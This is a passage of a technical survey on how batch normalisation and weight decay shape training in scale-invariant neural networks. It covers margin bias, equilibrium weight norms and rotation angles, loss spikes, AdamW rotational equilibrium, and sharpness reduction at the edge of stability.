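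Even with no leftover, which classifier does better depends on how new inputs differ from the training set. Suppose the test inputs in the two-point example are the training points plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies about 1.1% of test inputs and the equal-margin classifier about 7.9%. If the noise instead has a standard deviation of 1 and lies only along the direction $(1,1)$, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies about 4.0%, while the equal-margin classifier makes no errors because its weight vector points along $(1,-1)$, perpendicular to the noise.

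Cao and colleagues constructed a case that looks less artificial, using a linear convolutional network. The network applies a single filter $w$ to $P$ patches of each input, normalises the results over all patches and examples, then adds them up. If some $w$ gives every patch of every example the same margin, gradient descent converges to such a filter at the same kind of rate as before. Assuming that such a filter exists is a much stronger assumption about the data, because it requires $nP$ equations to hold at once rather than $n$.

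In the first learning problem, every patch of an example with label $y$ equals $yu + \xi$, where $u$ is a fixed signal and $\xi$ is strong random noise perpendicular to $u$, drawn separately for each patch. With $d = 2n$ dimensions and at least four patches per example, the noise vectors span every direction perpendicular to $u$. A filter that gives all patches the same margin must therefore be perpendicular to all of the noise vectors. This makes it a multiple of $u$, and its test error is zero.

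The maximum-margin classifier depends only on the sum of the patches in each example. It must satisfy $n$ constraints in $2n$ dimensions, and because the noise is much stronger than the signal, it can do so with a shorter filter by using the noise than by relying on the signal alone. Cao and colleagues proved that its test error stays above a positive constant.

In a second problem, most examples carry a strong signal, but a fraction $n^{-3/4}$ carry only a weak one, mixed with noise that resembles the strong signal. The classifier with equal patch margins has a test error of at most $n^{-10}$, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least $\tfrac14 n^{-3/4}$. Equalising the patch margins makes the filter use both signals.

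Cao and colleagues say that they could also construct problems where the maximum-margin classifier does better. Their examples show that the bias of batch normalisation can help, but not how often it helps on real data.

### Networks with nonlinear layers

The batch-normalised linear model is homogeneous of order 1 in $w$ and $\gamma$ together, and Cao and colleagues infer from Lyu and Li's theorem that the equal-margin solution is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. But the theorem concerns the direction of all the parameters together. Because $\gamma$ grows without limit while $w$ stays bounded, this combined direction tends to one with $w = 0$, where the model is undefined. The theorem therefore does not determine the direction of $w$.

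Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found a formulation that avoids this problem. They allow different parameters to scale at different rates. In a network with normalisation layers, the weights of the last layer have rate 1 and the scale-invariant weights before it have rate 0, because scaling them does nothing. The margin problem that replaces the one of Lyu and Li is

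$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\,\|\text{parameters with the highest rate}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Kunin and colleagues proved that gradient flow on an exponential loss leads to a KKT point of this problem. They assume that the network separates the data at some time, that the parameters converge after suitable rescaling, and that the highest-rate parameters are needed to separate the data. For the image network ResNet-18, only the weights and biases of the last layer count towards the norm.

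For the linear model, the problem is to minimise $\gamma^2$ subject to $\gamma m_i \ge 1$, which again maximises the smallest margin. If the distinct vectors $y_ix_i$ are linearly independent, any solution of the first-order conditions with positive margins has all its margins equal. This is because setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero makes each example's coefficient proportional to its margin, so every coefficient is positive and every constraint holds with equality. In this case the theorem of Kunin and colleagues gives the same limit as that of Cao and colleagues. Kunin and colleagues do not require a small initialisation, but they assume convergence and give no rate.

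For deep networks, Kunin and colleagues linked their result to neural collapse, a pattern observed in image classifiers when training continues after the training error reaches zero. The features in the last hidden layer become identical for all training examples of the same class. The class features form a regular simplex (for three classes, an equilateral triangle), and the last layer's weights line up with them. Kunin and colleagues proved that every global optimum of the margin problem has this structure if the network normalises the last hidden layer, has at least as many features as classes, and is flexible enough to give each training example any normalised feature vector. All training examples then have the same margin, so neural collapse is a nonlinear counterpart of the equal margins in the linear model.

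The theorem, however, guarantees only that gradient flow reaches a KKT point, which need not be a global optimum. Kunin and colleagues point out that scale-invariant weights grow under finite steps, which could change the result. The effects may also become visible only at training losses far lower than people reach in practice.

Penalising only some of the parameters can also make a classifier fragile. Kunin and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier that has no normalisation layers but whose coefficients scale at different rates. It separates two balls of radius $r$ whose centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. The standard maximum-margin classifier leaves a gap of $1 - r$ between each ball and the decision boundary, which is 0.49 at $r = 0.51$. At the same radius, in one of their settings, their formula gives a gap of 0.15 for the classifier with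 unevenly scaling coefficients.

There is little direct evidence from practical networks. Cao and colleagues trained VGG-16 with stochastic gradient descent to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with and without batch normalisation. They measured how much the activations of each neuron in the last hidden layer varied across the images that activated it. The activations were more uniform with batch normalisation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the network, the data and the training algorithm all differ from those in their theorem.

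Equal margins can also arise without normalisation. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that on nearly orthogonal data, gradient descent on such networks gives all training points the same normalised margin in the limit. To attribute uniform margins to batch normalisation, an experiment therefore needs to compare networks trained with and without it on data where gradient descent has different limits in the two cases.

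## What does weight decay do to scale-invariant weights?

Gradient steps can only lengthen scale-invariant weights, and as the weights lengthen, their direction turns more slowly. People usually train batch-normalised networks with weight decay, which shortens the weights at every step. Weight decay therefore controls how fast the direction of scale-invariant weights turns, but it cannot keep the model simple by shrinking them, which is the traditional reason for using it.

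### A penalty with nothing to trade off

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay acts as the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, which in ridge regression forces a compromise, because shorter weights give smaller outputs and fit the data less well. van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that normalisation removes the compromise. Multiplying $w$ by some $c$ between 0 and 1 gives

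$$L(cw) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|cw\|^2 = L(w) + c^2\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Shrinking scale-invariant weights lowers the penalty without changing the loss. The penalised objective therefore has no minimum at any positive length, and at $w = 0$ the normalised output is undefined. The penalty doesn't favour any direction, since it can be made as small as we like in all of them. A simple function and a complicated one with the same loss are therefore equally good under the penalised objective, for any $\lambda$.

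Gradient flow leads to the same conclusion. With decay, the weights obey $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w) - \lambda w$. The gradient is perpendicular to $w$, so the length of $w$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Li and Arora (2019) note in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that the direction then follows the same path as without decay, but at an ever-increasing speed. If all the trainable weights are scale-invariant, the network therefore passes through the same functions as it would without decay, but reaches them sooner.

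With finite steps, decay has a lasting effect, because each gradient step also lengthens the weights.

### The balance between growth and shrinkage

A step with weight decay first multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and then adds a gradient step perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w_t\|^2},$$

where $G$ is again the size of the mini-batch gradient on the unit sphere. Decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w_t\|^2$ from the squared length, which is more when the weights are long. The gradient step adds $\eta^2G^2/\|w_t\|^2$, which is more when they are short. If $G$ stays constant, the two cancel at

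$$\|w\|^2 = G\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} .$$

At this length the effective learning rate is $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}/G$. Multiplying by the gradient size $G$ gives the angle by which each step turns the weights, which is approximately

$$\varphi = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda} .$$

Because the gradient size cancels, two weight vectors with very different gradients settle at different lengths but turn by the same angle per step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, that angle is 0.01 radian, or 0.57°.

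To see how long this takes, square the recursion. Ignoring small terms, $\|w\|^4$ moves a fraction $4\eta\lambda$ of the way to its equilibrium value at each step, so the approach takes a time of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$, which is 20,000 steps in this example. For weights that start at length 1 with $G = 1$, the effective learning rate evolves as follows:

| Steps | Effective learning rate with decay | Effective learning rate without decay |
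|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.0071 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0022 |

Decay hardly matters at first, but later it stops the effective learning rate from shrinking towards zero. Weights that start longer than the equilibrium length of 3.16 shrink towards it, and from length 10 they take about 27,000 steps to come within 10% of it. The equilibrium also keeps the weights long enough that the constant $\epsilon$ has little effect.

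The scaling law from the case without decay still holds if we also rescale $\lambda$. Multiplying the initial weights by $c$ and the learning rate by $c^2$, and dividing $\lambda$ by $c^2$, leaves the path of the direction unchanged. A run therefore depends on only two numbers, the initial effective learning rate $\eta/\|w_0\|^2$ and the product $\eta\lambda$. The initial effective learning rate has less effect on the length of the weights as training goes on. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call $\eta\lambda$ the intrinsic learning rate.

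van Laarhoven had already derived that the length is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, but on the assumption that training had converged. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noticed a contradiction here in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*: if every step turns the weights by a fixed angle, training has not converged. They proved that the squared length approaches its equilibrium value exponentially fast, up to some remaining fluctuation, under a weaker assumption. The average squared gradient on the unit sphere must stay steady, and individual gradients must not come too close to zero. A network can meet these conditions long before it has finished learning.

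### Tests on image networks

van Laarhoven trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. With SGD, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, as we would expect if the product is what matters. (The paper prints the equilibrium effective learning rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but its own formula for the length gives $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.) When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to unit length after every step, the effect of $\lambda$ on test error almost disappeared, except at very large values. This is good evidence that decay had acted through the length of the weights.

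Wan and colleagues measured the angles while training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. For these settings, the formula predicts 0.0063 radian per step. They also trained with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients, each discounted by a factor $\alpha$ per step. The predicted angle is then $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda/(1+\alpha)}$, or 0.0046 radian for $\alpha = 0.9$. In the convolutional layer they plotted, the measured angles settled at the predicted values both with and without momentum. The lengths also matched the predictions, but this is a weaker test because the predicted length uses the measured gradient size, while the predicted angle depends only on settings the user chose.

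Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, checked every normalised layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with $\eta = 0.1$ and the same $\lambda$. At equilibrium, the gradient should be $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta} \approx 0.045$ times as long as the weights. The layers' ratios differed at first, but quickly converged to this value and stayed there for the rest of the 100 epochs.

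Most training runs lower the learning rate along the way, which upsets the balance. If $\eta$ falls by a factor of 10, the effective learning rate at once falls by 10 too. The weights are then too long for the new balance, so they shrink, and the effective learning rate climbs back until it is only $\sqrt{10}$ times lower than before the cut. Wan and colleagues estimate that after a cut by a factor $k$ this takes at least

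$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\log k}{4\eta\lambda}$$

steps, with $\eta$ the new learning rate.

Wan and colleagues tested this with a common ImageNet schedule, which starts at $\eta = 0.1$ and divides by 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 80. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the estimated time to reach equilibrium after the first cut is about 58,000 steps, or roughly 12 epochs, and the angle reached its new value within 15 epochs. After the second cut the estimate is about 580,000 steps, which is longer than the entire run, and the angle stayed below its equilibrium value until the end. They then divided the weight lengths by $10^{1/4}$ at every cut, which puts the weights at the new equilibrium immediately, and the measured angle matched the prediction throughout. They found the same lag when they trained an object detector on MSCOCO, and the same rescaling removed it.

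### Does the product also determine what the network learns?

A settled length and a steady angle don't determine which functions the network visits. Li, Lyu and Arora made a much bolder claim about those functions, the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture. Suppose you train many copies of a network from random starts and record their outputs on a given input. They conjectured that after on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the distribution of those outputs no longer depends on how training began. The general theory of noisy gradient descent guarantees only that this happens within a time exponential in $1/\eta$, far longer than anyone trains.

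The conjecture is about outputs because the weights do not settle. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the weights at two epochs kept increasing with the number of epochs between them, even after accuracy had stopped changing. Li, Lyu and Arora have not proved the conjecture, and they note it fails for some starting points, such as a network whose units are all inactive.

Their most careful test used a small convolutional network on MNIST, with every non-scale-invariant parameter frozen. They ran each of three schedules 500 times. One kept the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$ constant at 0.1. Another started with $\eta$ four times higher and halved it every 40 epochs, and the third did the same with $\lambda$. From epoch 81 all three had the same $\eta\lambda$, and their average training and test errors became almost the same. The errors remained the same when they later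 removed the decay and lowered the learning rate to 0.01.

On CIFAR-10, five runs of a 32-layer residual network followed random schedules for 500 epochs and then switched to the same settings. Their accuracies and weight lengths became similar, and after a final cut in the learning rate, each run reached a best test accuracy of about 95%.

To test the timescale, Li, Lyu and Arora let VGG16 networks reach equilibrium, then divided $\eta$ by 10 and multiplied $\lambda$ by 10. This left $\eta\lambda$ unchanged but cut the effective learning rate to a tenth of its equilibrium value. The number of steps the networks needed to recover was nearly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

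The choice of $\eta\lambda$ affects accuracy as well as speed. On CIFAR-10, a network that had reached the equilibrium of a smaller $\eta\lambda$ did better on test images after the final cut in the learning rate. So weight decay can improve generalisation even though the penalty does not distinguish between functions. Li, Lyu and Arora leave open why this happens. One candidate explanation is that the noisy motion at equilibrium moves networks towards flatter minima.

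### Decay as an exponentially growing learning rate

Li and Arora proved that you can remove weight decay from a scale-invariant network and get exactly the same sequence of functions by raising the learning rate exponentially. Without momentum, the proof takes a few lines. Let $r = 1 - \eta\lambda$ and define rescaled weights $\tilde w_t = w_t/r^t$, which point in the same direction as $w_t$. Dividing the update by $r^{t+1}$ gives

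$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \tilde w_t - \eta\,r^{-t-1}\,\nabla L(r^t\tilde w_t) .$$

Shrinking scale-invariant weights by $r^t$ multiplies their gradient by $r^{-t}$, so

$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \tilde w_t - \eta\,r^{-2t-1}\,\nabla L(\tilde w_t) .$$

The rescaled weights follow gradient descent without decay, at the learning rate $\eta(1-\eta\lambda)^{-2t-1}$. They grow without limit, and the rising learning rate compensates for their increasing length.

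A similar equivalence holds with momentum, and the growth is then faster. Li and Arora trained the 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and momentum 0.9. The matching schedule multiplies the learning rate by 1.481 every epoch, so 80 epochs would take it from 0.1 to about 4 trillion. When they replaced the decay with such schedules, the runs had similar trajectories and accuracy to the originals. (The small differences came from a momentum correction at each cut in the learning rate, which they left out.)

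The equivalence is exact for any scale-invariant loss, even if the length of the weights has not settled. It also explains why weight decay can change the result of training in these networks without favouring one function over another, because removing the decay amounts to choosing a different learning-rate schedule.

Li and Arora also show that decay and normalisation together can prevent convergence. They considered a linear classifier on separable Gaussian data. With either decay or batch normalisation alone, SGD with suitable settings gets close to the best classifier. With both, the error keeps returning to a level of order $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, even with very large mini-batches. If the weights' direction gets too close to the best one, the gradients become too small to offset the decay. The weights then shrink until a single step moves their direction away from the best one again.

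### When the balance breaks down

In deep networks the same mechanism can cause training to collapse. The balance depends on $G$ staying roughly constant, but $G$ can fall towards zero once a network fits its training data.

In the planar example with loss $1 - \cos\theta$, suppose training has almost converged, with $\eta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a squared length of 2. The gradient is close to zero, so decay reduces the squared length by about 2% per step. Near the minimum, descent is stable only while the effective learning rate is below about 2, which requires a squared length above about 0.5. The squared length falls below this threshold after about 70 steps. Each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the error it corrects, so the error grows until the direction jumps away from the minimum. The gradient is then large again, which lengthens the weights and restores stability.

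Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) found this cycle in image networks, in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*. They trained a three-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs at constant learning rates. In their main experiments every trainable weight was scale-invariant. Each cycle had three phases:

- While the loss was high, large gradients lengthened the weights.
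- Once the training error was near zero, decay outweighed the gradients and the weights shrank.
- When the effective learning rate became too high, the loss shot up, and the weights quickly lengthened again.

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the small network on CIFAR-10 went through such cycles at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3, and the cycles were shorter at higher rates. At a learning rate of 0.001, the weights did not shrink enough within 1,000 epochs, and at a learning rate of 1, the loss never became low.

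To check the cause, Lobacheva and colleagues repeated a run that had collapsed at epoch 200, this time holding the length constant from epoch 150, and the collapse did not occur. When they held the length constant from epoch 180 instead, the loss still rose once, but no further collapse followed. They also replaced the single equilibrium length with a range. If the size of the gradient on the unit sphere stays between $\ell$ and $M$, the squared length ends up between $\ell\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$ and $M\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. The range is narrow when mini-batch noise keeps the gradients steady and wide when the gradients nearly vanish.

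Full-batch training has no such noise, so collapses should be more common. Li, Lyu and Arora trained their residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and weight decay. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there for long.

Collapses also occurred with momentum and with a trainable last layer. Lobacheva and colleagues suggest that people rarely see them because most runs are too short and lower the learning rate during training. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, delays collapses because the network takes longer to fit the data. Early in training, test error fell after each collapse, to a lower level than in the runs that kept the length of the weights constant.

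Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, used a similar argument to explain loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Let $\rho$ be the spherical sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss when the weights are rescaled to unit length. At length $\|w\|$ the curvature is $\rho/\|w\|^2$. Gradient descent is stable only if $\eta$ times the curvature is at most 2, so the length must satisfy

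$$\|w\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}} .$$

The same condition limits the effective learning rate to $2/\rho$. Substituting the equilibrium value of that rate gives $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda} \le 2G/\rho$, so an equilibrium is stable only if the gradients are large enough relative to the curvature. Strong weight decay, sharp minima and vanishing gradients make this harder to satisfy.

Li, Zhou and Xu trained fully connected networks on MNIST with decay coefficients $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.03. Spikes became more pronounced as $\lambda$ rose in networks with batch or layer normalisation, but not in networks without normalisation. In the normalised networks, spikes coincided with periods when a layer's length was below a boundary like the one above, with the curvature measured along the gradient. The researchers filtered out brief crossings of the boundary, since these risk instability but need not cause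 a spike.

They also trained a transformer with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). Spikes became more frequent as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, and less frequent when they switched off decay in the feed-forward layers. Decay values of 0.5 and 1 are very high; Defazio used 0.05 for a language model. The transformer is also not exactly scale-invariant, and its optimiser was not plain gradient descent, so the result fits the explanation but doesn't test the boundary.

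### Adam-type optimisers and transformers

Transformers usually train with AdamW, which divides each coordinate of the gradient (averaged over recent steps) by its recent typical size and applies weight decay separately. The total change that one gradient causes over later steps then has length of about $\eta\sqrt{C}$ for a vector of $C$ weights, however large the gradient was. If these changes are perpendicular to $w$ on average, the balance becomes

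$$2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2 = \eta^2C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|w\| = \sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}} .$$

Kosson and colleagues derived this result, and the corresponding angle per step,

$$\varphi = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

where $\beta_1$ sets how long the average over past gradients lasts. They call the state rotational equilibrium. Their derivation treats training as a random walk, in which mini-batch noise swamps the true gradient. Even so, the predicted angles matched those measured in the scale-invariant layers of a ResNet-50 trained with SGD and of GPT2-124M, a small language model, trained with AdamW. They had made the language model's neurons scale-invariant by normalising its weights.

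The older method, Adam with an L2 penalty, also divides the penalty's gradient by the typical gradient size. Layers with large gradients therefore decay less, and the layers turn at different rates. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these rates varied by a factor of about 30, and the best accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with AdamW. Kosson and colleagues roughly closed this gap by forcing all layers to turn at the same rate, which suggests that AdamW's advantage comes mainly from turning the layers at similar rates.

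If the benefit of decay comes from controlling the angle, direct control of the angle should be able to replace it. Kosson and colleagues removed the decay, held the weight lengths constant, and turned each weight vector by the predicted equilibrium angle on average. With no further tuning, they obtained these results:

| Task | AdamW with decay | AdamW without decay | Controlled rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
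| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| DeiT tiny on ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 72.1 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT2-124M on OpenWebText, loss (lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| Small transformer, German to English, BLEU score | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Controlled rotation did poorly on translation at first because it imposed the very slow rotation of equilibrium from the start of training. The original weight decay was so weak that the network never came near that equilibrium. After light tuning, controlled rotation scored 34.7 on translation and 72.5% on ImageNet.

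Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to larger models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the length of each weight matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay was about 10% more token-efficient than AdamW at reaching a given loss. With Hyperball instead of weight decay, the advantage was 20–30%. Fixing the lengths can therefore work better than decay, perhaps because decay controls the angle only after a delay.

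This delay also appears at the end of training. As a schedule takes $\eta$ towards zero, the equilibrium ratio of gradient to weight length, $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$, rises steeply, so the weights shrink and the gradients grow. In a 120-million-parameter language model that Defazio trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. Reducing $\lambda$ in proportion to $\eta$ keeps the equilibrium ratio fixed, and in this model it removed most of the increase and lowered the loss. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* reports a similar pattern for Muon. With constant decay, the typical size of the weights fell by roughly 60% from its peak, while scaling the decay with the learning rate kept it nearly constant.

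All these formulas assume that updates have almost no component along the weights. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) derives how small this component must be. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the update and the outward direction. If $c$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, the usual equilibrium holds. If it is much larger, the outward component determines the weights' length, and the angle per step becomes about $\eta\lambda/c$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.014. As with Muon, exact scale invariance does not guarantee a small $c$, because the AdamW update is not the gradient.

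### Layers that are not scale-invariant

When the length of a parameter vector affects the output, the penalty once again trades size against fit. The scale $\gamma$ of the batch-normalised linear classifier is a simple case. Once every margin equals 1, the exponential loss is $e^{-\gamma}$, and without decay $\gamma$ grows for ever. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\gamma^2$ creates a minimum where

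$$e^{-\gamma} = \lambda\gamma ,$$

which is at $\gamma \approx 5.8$ for $\lambda = 0.0005$ and at 3.9 for a decay ten times stronger. The learning rate does not appear in this equation. Decay on $\gamma$ limits how confident the classifier can become, which is regularisation in the ordinary sense.

In a deep ReLU network, this applies mainly to the last layers, since the $\gamma$s and $\beta$s of an inner layer are themselves scale-invariant. In van Laarhoven's preliminary experiments, decay on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ made no difference. But in *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) sorted the $\gamma$s of residual networks into four categories and found that decay improved performance in some categories and reduced it in others.

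These layers can also rotate at a different rate. In the ResNet-50 of Kosson and colleagues, the last layer rotated more slowly than the formula predicts. Its gradient had an outward component that cancelled part of the weight decay, so the layer's weights had a larger norm. The deviation was fairly small, and even in a GPT2 model without normalised weights, the measured angles were often close to the scale-invariant prediction.

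Decay also shrinks the scale-invariant layers more than the output layer. When Li, Zhou and Xu raised $\lambda$ in a batch-normalised network on MNIST, the final weights moved mainly towards the point where the scale-invariant layers are zero and the output layer is unchanged. This is because shrinking the output layer affects the fit and can increase the loss, while shrinking the layers before a normalisation does not.

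## Do normalised networks drift towards flatter minima?

Weight decay benefits scale-invariant networks, possibly because it leads training to flatter minima, around which the loss rises slowly. Many researchers believe that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, but the usual measure of sharpness does not work for normalised networks.

### Sharpness on the unit sphere

That measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $\nabla^2 L(w)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It gives the curvature in the steepest direction. For scale-invariant weights, differentiating $\nabla L(cw) = \nabla L(w)/c$ once more gives

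$$\nabla^2 L(cw) = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\nabla^2 L(w).$$

Making the weights ten times longer divides the curvature by 100 and leaves the network's function the same. In the planar example with loss $1 - \cos\theta$, the curvature at the minimum is 1 when the weights have length 1, and 0.01 when they have length 10. Rescaling the weights can therefore make any minimum look as flat or as sharp as we like.

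Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, therefore use the spherical sharpness, the curvature at unit length that set the boundary for loss spikes:

$$\rho(w) = \lambda_{\max}\!\left(\nabla^2 L\!\left(\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)\right) = \|w\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\nabla^2 L(w)\right).$$

Multiplying all the weights by a common factor does not change $\rho$. But batch normalisation makes each filter scale-invariant separately, and $\rho$ still depends on the filters' relative lengths. Kodryan and colleagues modelled a network as a sum of functions $\alpha_i x_i^2/(x_i^2+y_i^2)$. At a minimum every $x_i$ is zero, and the curvature along $x_i$ is $2\alpha_i/y_i^2$. With $\alpha = 1, 2, 4$, a total length of 1 and three pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of equal length, $\rho$ is 24. Making the squared lengths proportional to the $\alpha_i$ lowers it to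 14 without changing the direction of any pair. A fall in spherical sharpness can therefore come partly from rebalancing the filters' lengths, which does not change what the network computes.

### How training reaches the edge of stability

Lyu and colleagues studied full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, on a loss for which all the trainable weights are scale-invariant. We again write $\tilde\eta$ for the effective learning rate, which they also divide by $1 - \eta\lambda$, though this makes almost no difference. Each step lowers the loss as long as $\tilde\eta$ stays below $2/\rho$, with $\rho$ measured along the whole step.

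Close to a minimum, weight decay shrinks the weights until $\tilde\eta$ reaches $2/\rho$, the edge of stability. In the previous section, crossing this edge caused loss spikes. If $\eta\lambda$ is small enough, the weights still start to overshoot the minimum, but this increases the gradient, which makes the weights grow again before the loss has risen much. Training then hovers around the edge.

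The ordinary sharpness, $\lambda_{\max}(\nabla^2 L(w))$, equals $2/\eta$ at the edge of stability. In earlier experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that it tends to climb to about $2/\eta$ in many kinds of network and then stay there. For normalised networks with weight decay, Lyu and colleagues attribute the climb to the shrinking length of the weights. The ordinary sharpness can therefore rise while the spherical sharpness falls.

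### Why the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Let $x$ be the displacement of the direction from a nearby minimiser, and $H$ the Hessian there at unit length. One step changes $x$ to approximately $(I - \tilde\eta H)x$. It multiplies the component of $x$ along the steepest direction $v$ by $1 - \tilde\eta\rho \approx -1$. In the other directions that leave the set of minimisers, the factor lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, so those components decay. The displacement then alternates between $hv$ and $-hv$ at successive steps.

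An overparameterised model has a continuous set of minimisers, $\Gamma$, and the sharpness varies along it. At distance $h$ from a point $\phi$ of $\Gamma$, the loss exceeds its minimum by about $\tfrac12\rho(\phi)h^2$, which is smaller where $\rho$ is smaller. The gradient therefore has a small component $\tfrac12 h^2\nabla\rho$ along $\Gamma$. This component is the same at $hv$ and $-hv$, so it doesn't cancel over the oscillation. With $\tilde\eta = 2/\rho$, each step moves $\phi$ by

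$$-h^2\,\nabla\log\rho(\phi).$$

A short heuristic calculation gives the size of $h$. The gradient at distance $h$ has size $\rho h$, so a step raises the squared length of the weights by a fraction $(\tilde\eta\rho h)^2 = 4h^2$, and decay lowers it by a fraction $2\eta\lambda$. For training to stay at the edge, $\tilde\eta\rho$ must remain near 2, so the average changes in $\log\tilde\eta$ and $\log\rho$ must cancel:

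$$2\eta\lambda - 4h^2 - h^2\,\|\nabla\log\rho\|^2 = 0 .$$

Solving for $h^2$ and letting each step count as a time $\eta\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\tau} = -\frac{2\,\nabla\log\rho(\phi)}{4 + \|\nabla\log\rho(\phi)\|^2},$$

where the gradient is taken along $\Gamma$. This is the sharpness-reduction flow of Lyu and colleagues. Their proof also handles the fact that $h$ and $\tilde\eta$ keep rising and falling in cycles, by showing that the average over a cycle is enough.

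The flow reduces sharpness slowly. Under it, $\log\rho$ falls at a rate of at most 2 per unit of $\tau$, so the sharpness can fall by at most a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 20,000 steps when $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$. This limit holds because $\rho \approx 2\|w\|^2/\eta$ at the edge, and weight decay can shrink $\|w\|^2$ no faster than that rate.

The theorem assumes that

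- the loss is scale-invariant in all trainable weights and four times continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks;
- $\Gamma$ is a smooth surface of local minimisers on the unit sphere, and the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves it;
- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is unique everywhere on $\Gamma$;
- $\eta\lambda$ is sufficiently small;
- training starts close to $\Gamma$ and near the edge of stability, with a tiny random displacement.

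The direction moves only because of the displacement, since the gradient would otherwise be exactly zero. The direction very probably stays within a distance of roughly $(\eta\lambda)^{1/4}$ of the flow for a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. A separate theorem shows that a run that has come close enough to a minimiser reaches the edge. Lyu and colleagues do not prove that a deep network gets close to a global minimiser, or that the flow always ends at the flattest one.

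### Batch-normalised regression with weight decay

For regression, the flow ends at the flattest solution. We saw that batch-normalised descent without weight decay leaves the part of $w$ outside the span of the inputs, $w^\perp$, unchanged, and that this part distorts the predictor. Lyu and colleagues added weight decay and fixed the scale and shift so that the outputs have the same mean and variance as the targets. They proved that the sharpness-reduction flow then converges to the minimum-norm solution from any starting point.

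The curvature formula from the section on regression shows what sharpness means here. If $p$ is the weight vector of a predictor that fits the data, its spherical sharpness is

$$\rho = \|p\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H^*),$$

so the flattest solution is the shortest one. In the earlier example with three coordinates, the predictor $(1, 1, 1.41)$ has a sharpness of 7.3 and the minimum-norm predictor $(1, 1, 0)$ has 3.6.

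A direct argument also gives this result. The gradient does not change $w^\perp$, so decay shrinks it by a factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. Decay also shrinks the part inside the span, but at the edge of stability the oscillation keeps lengthening that part again, so the share of $w^\perp$ tends to zero. Any finite learning rate, however small, therefore leads to a different limit from gradient flow, where there is no oscillation, both parts shrink in proportion, and $w^\perp$ stays in the predictor.

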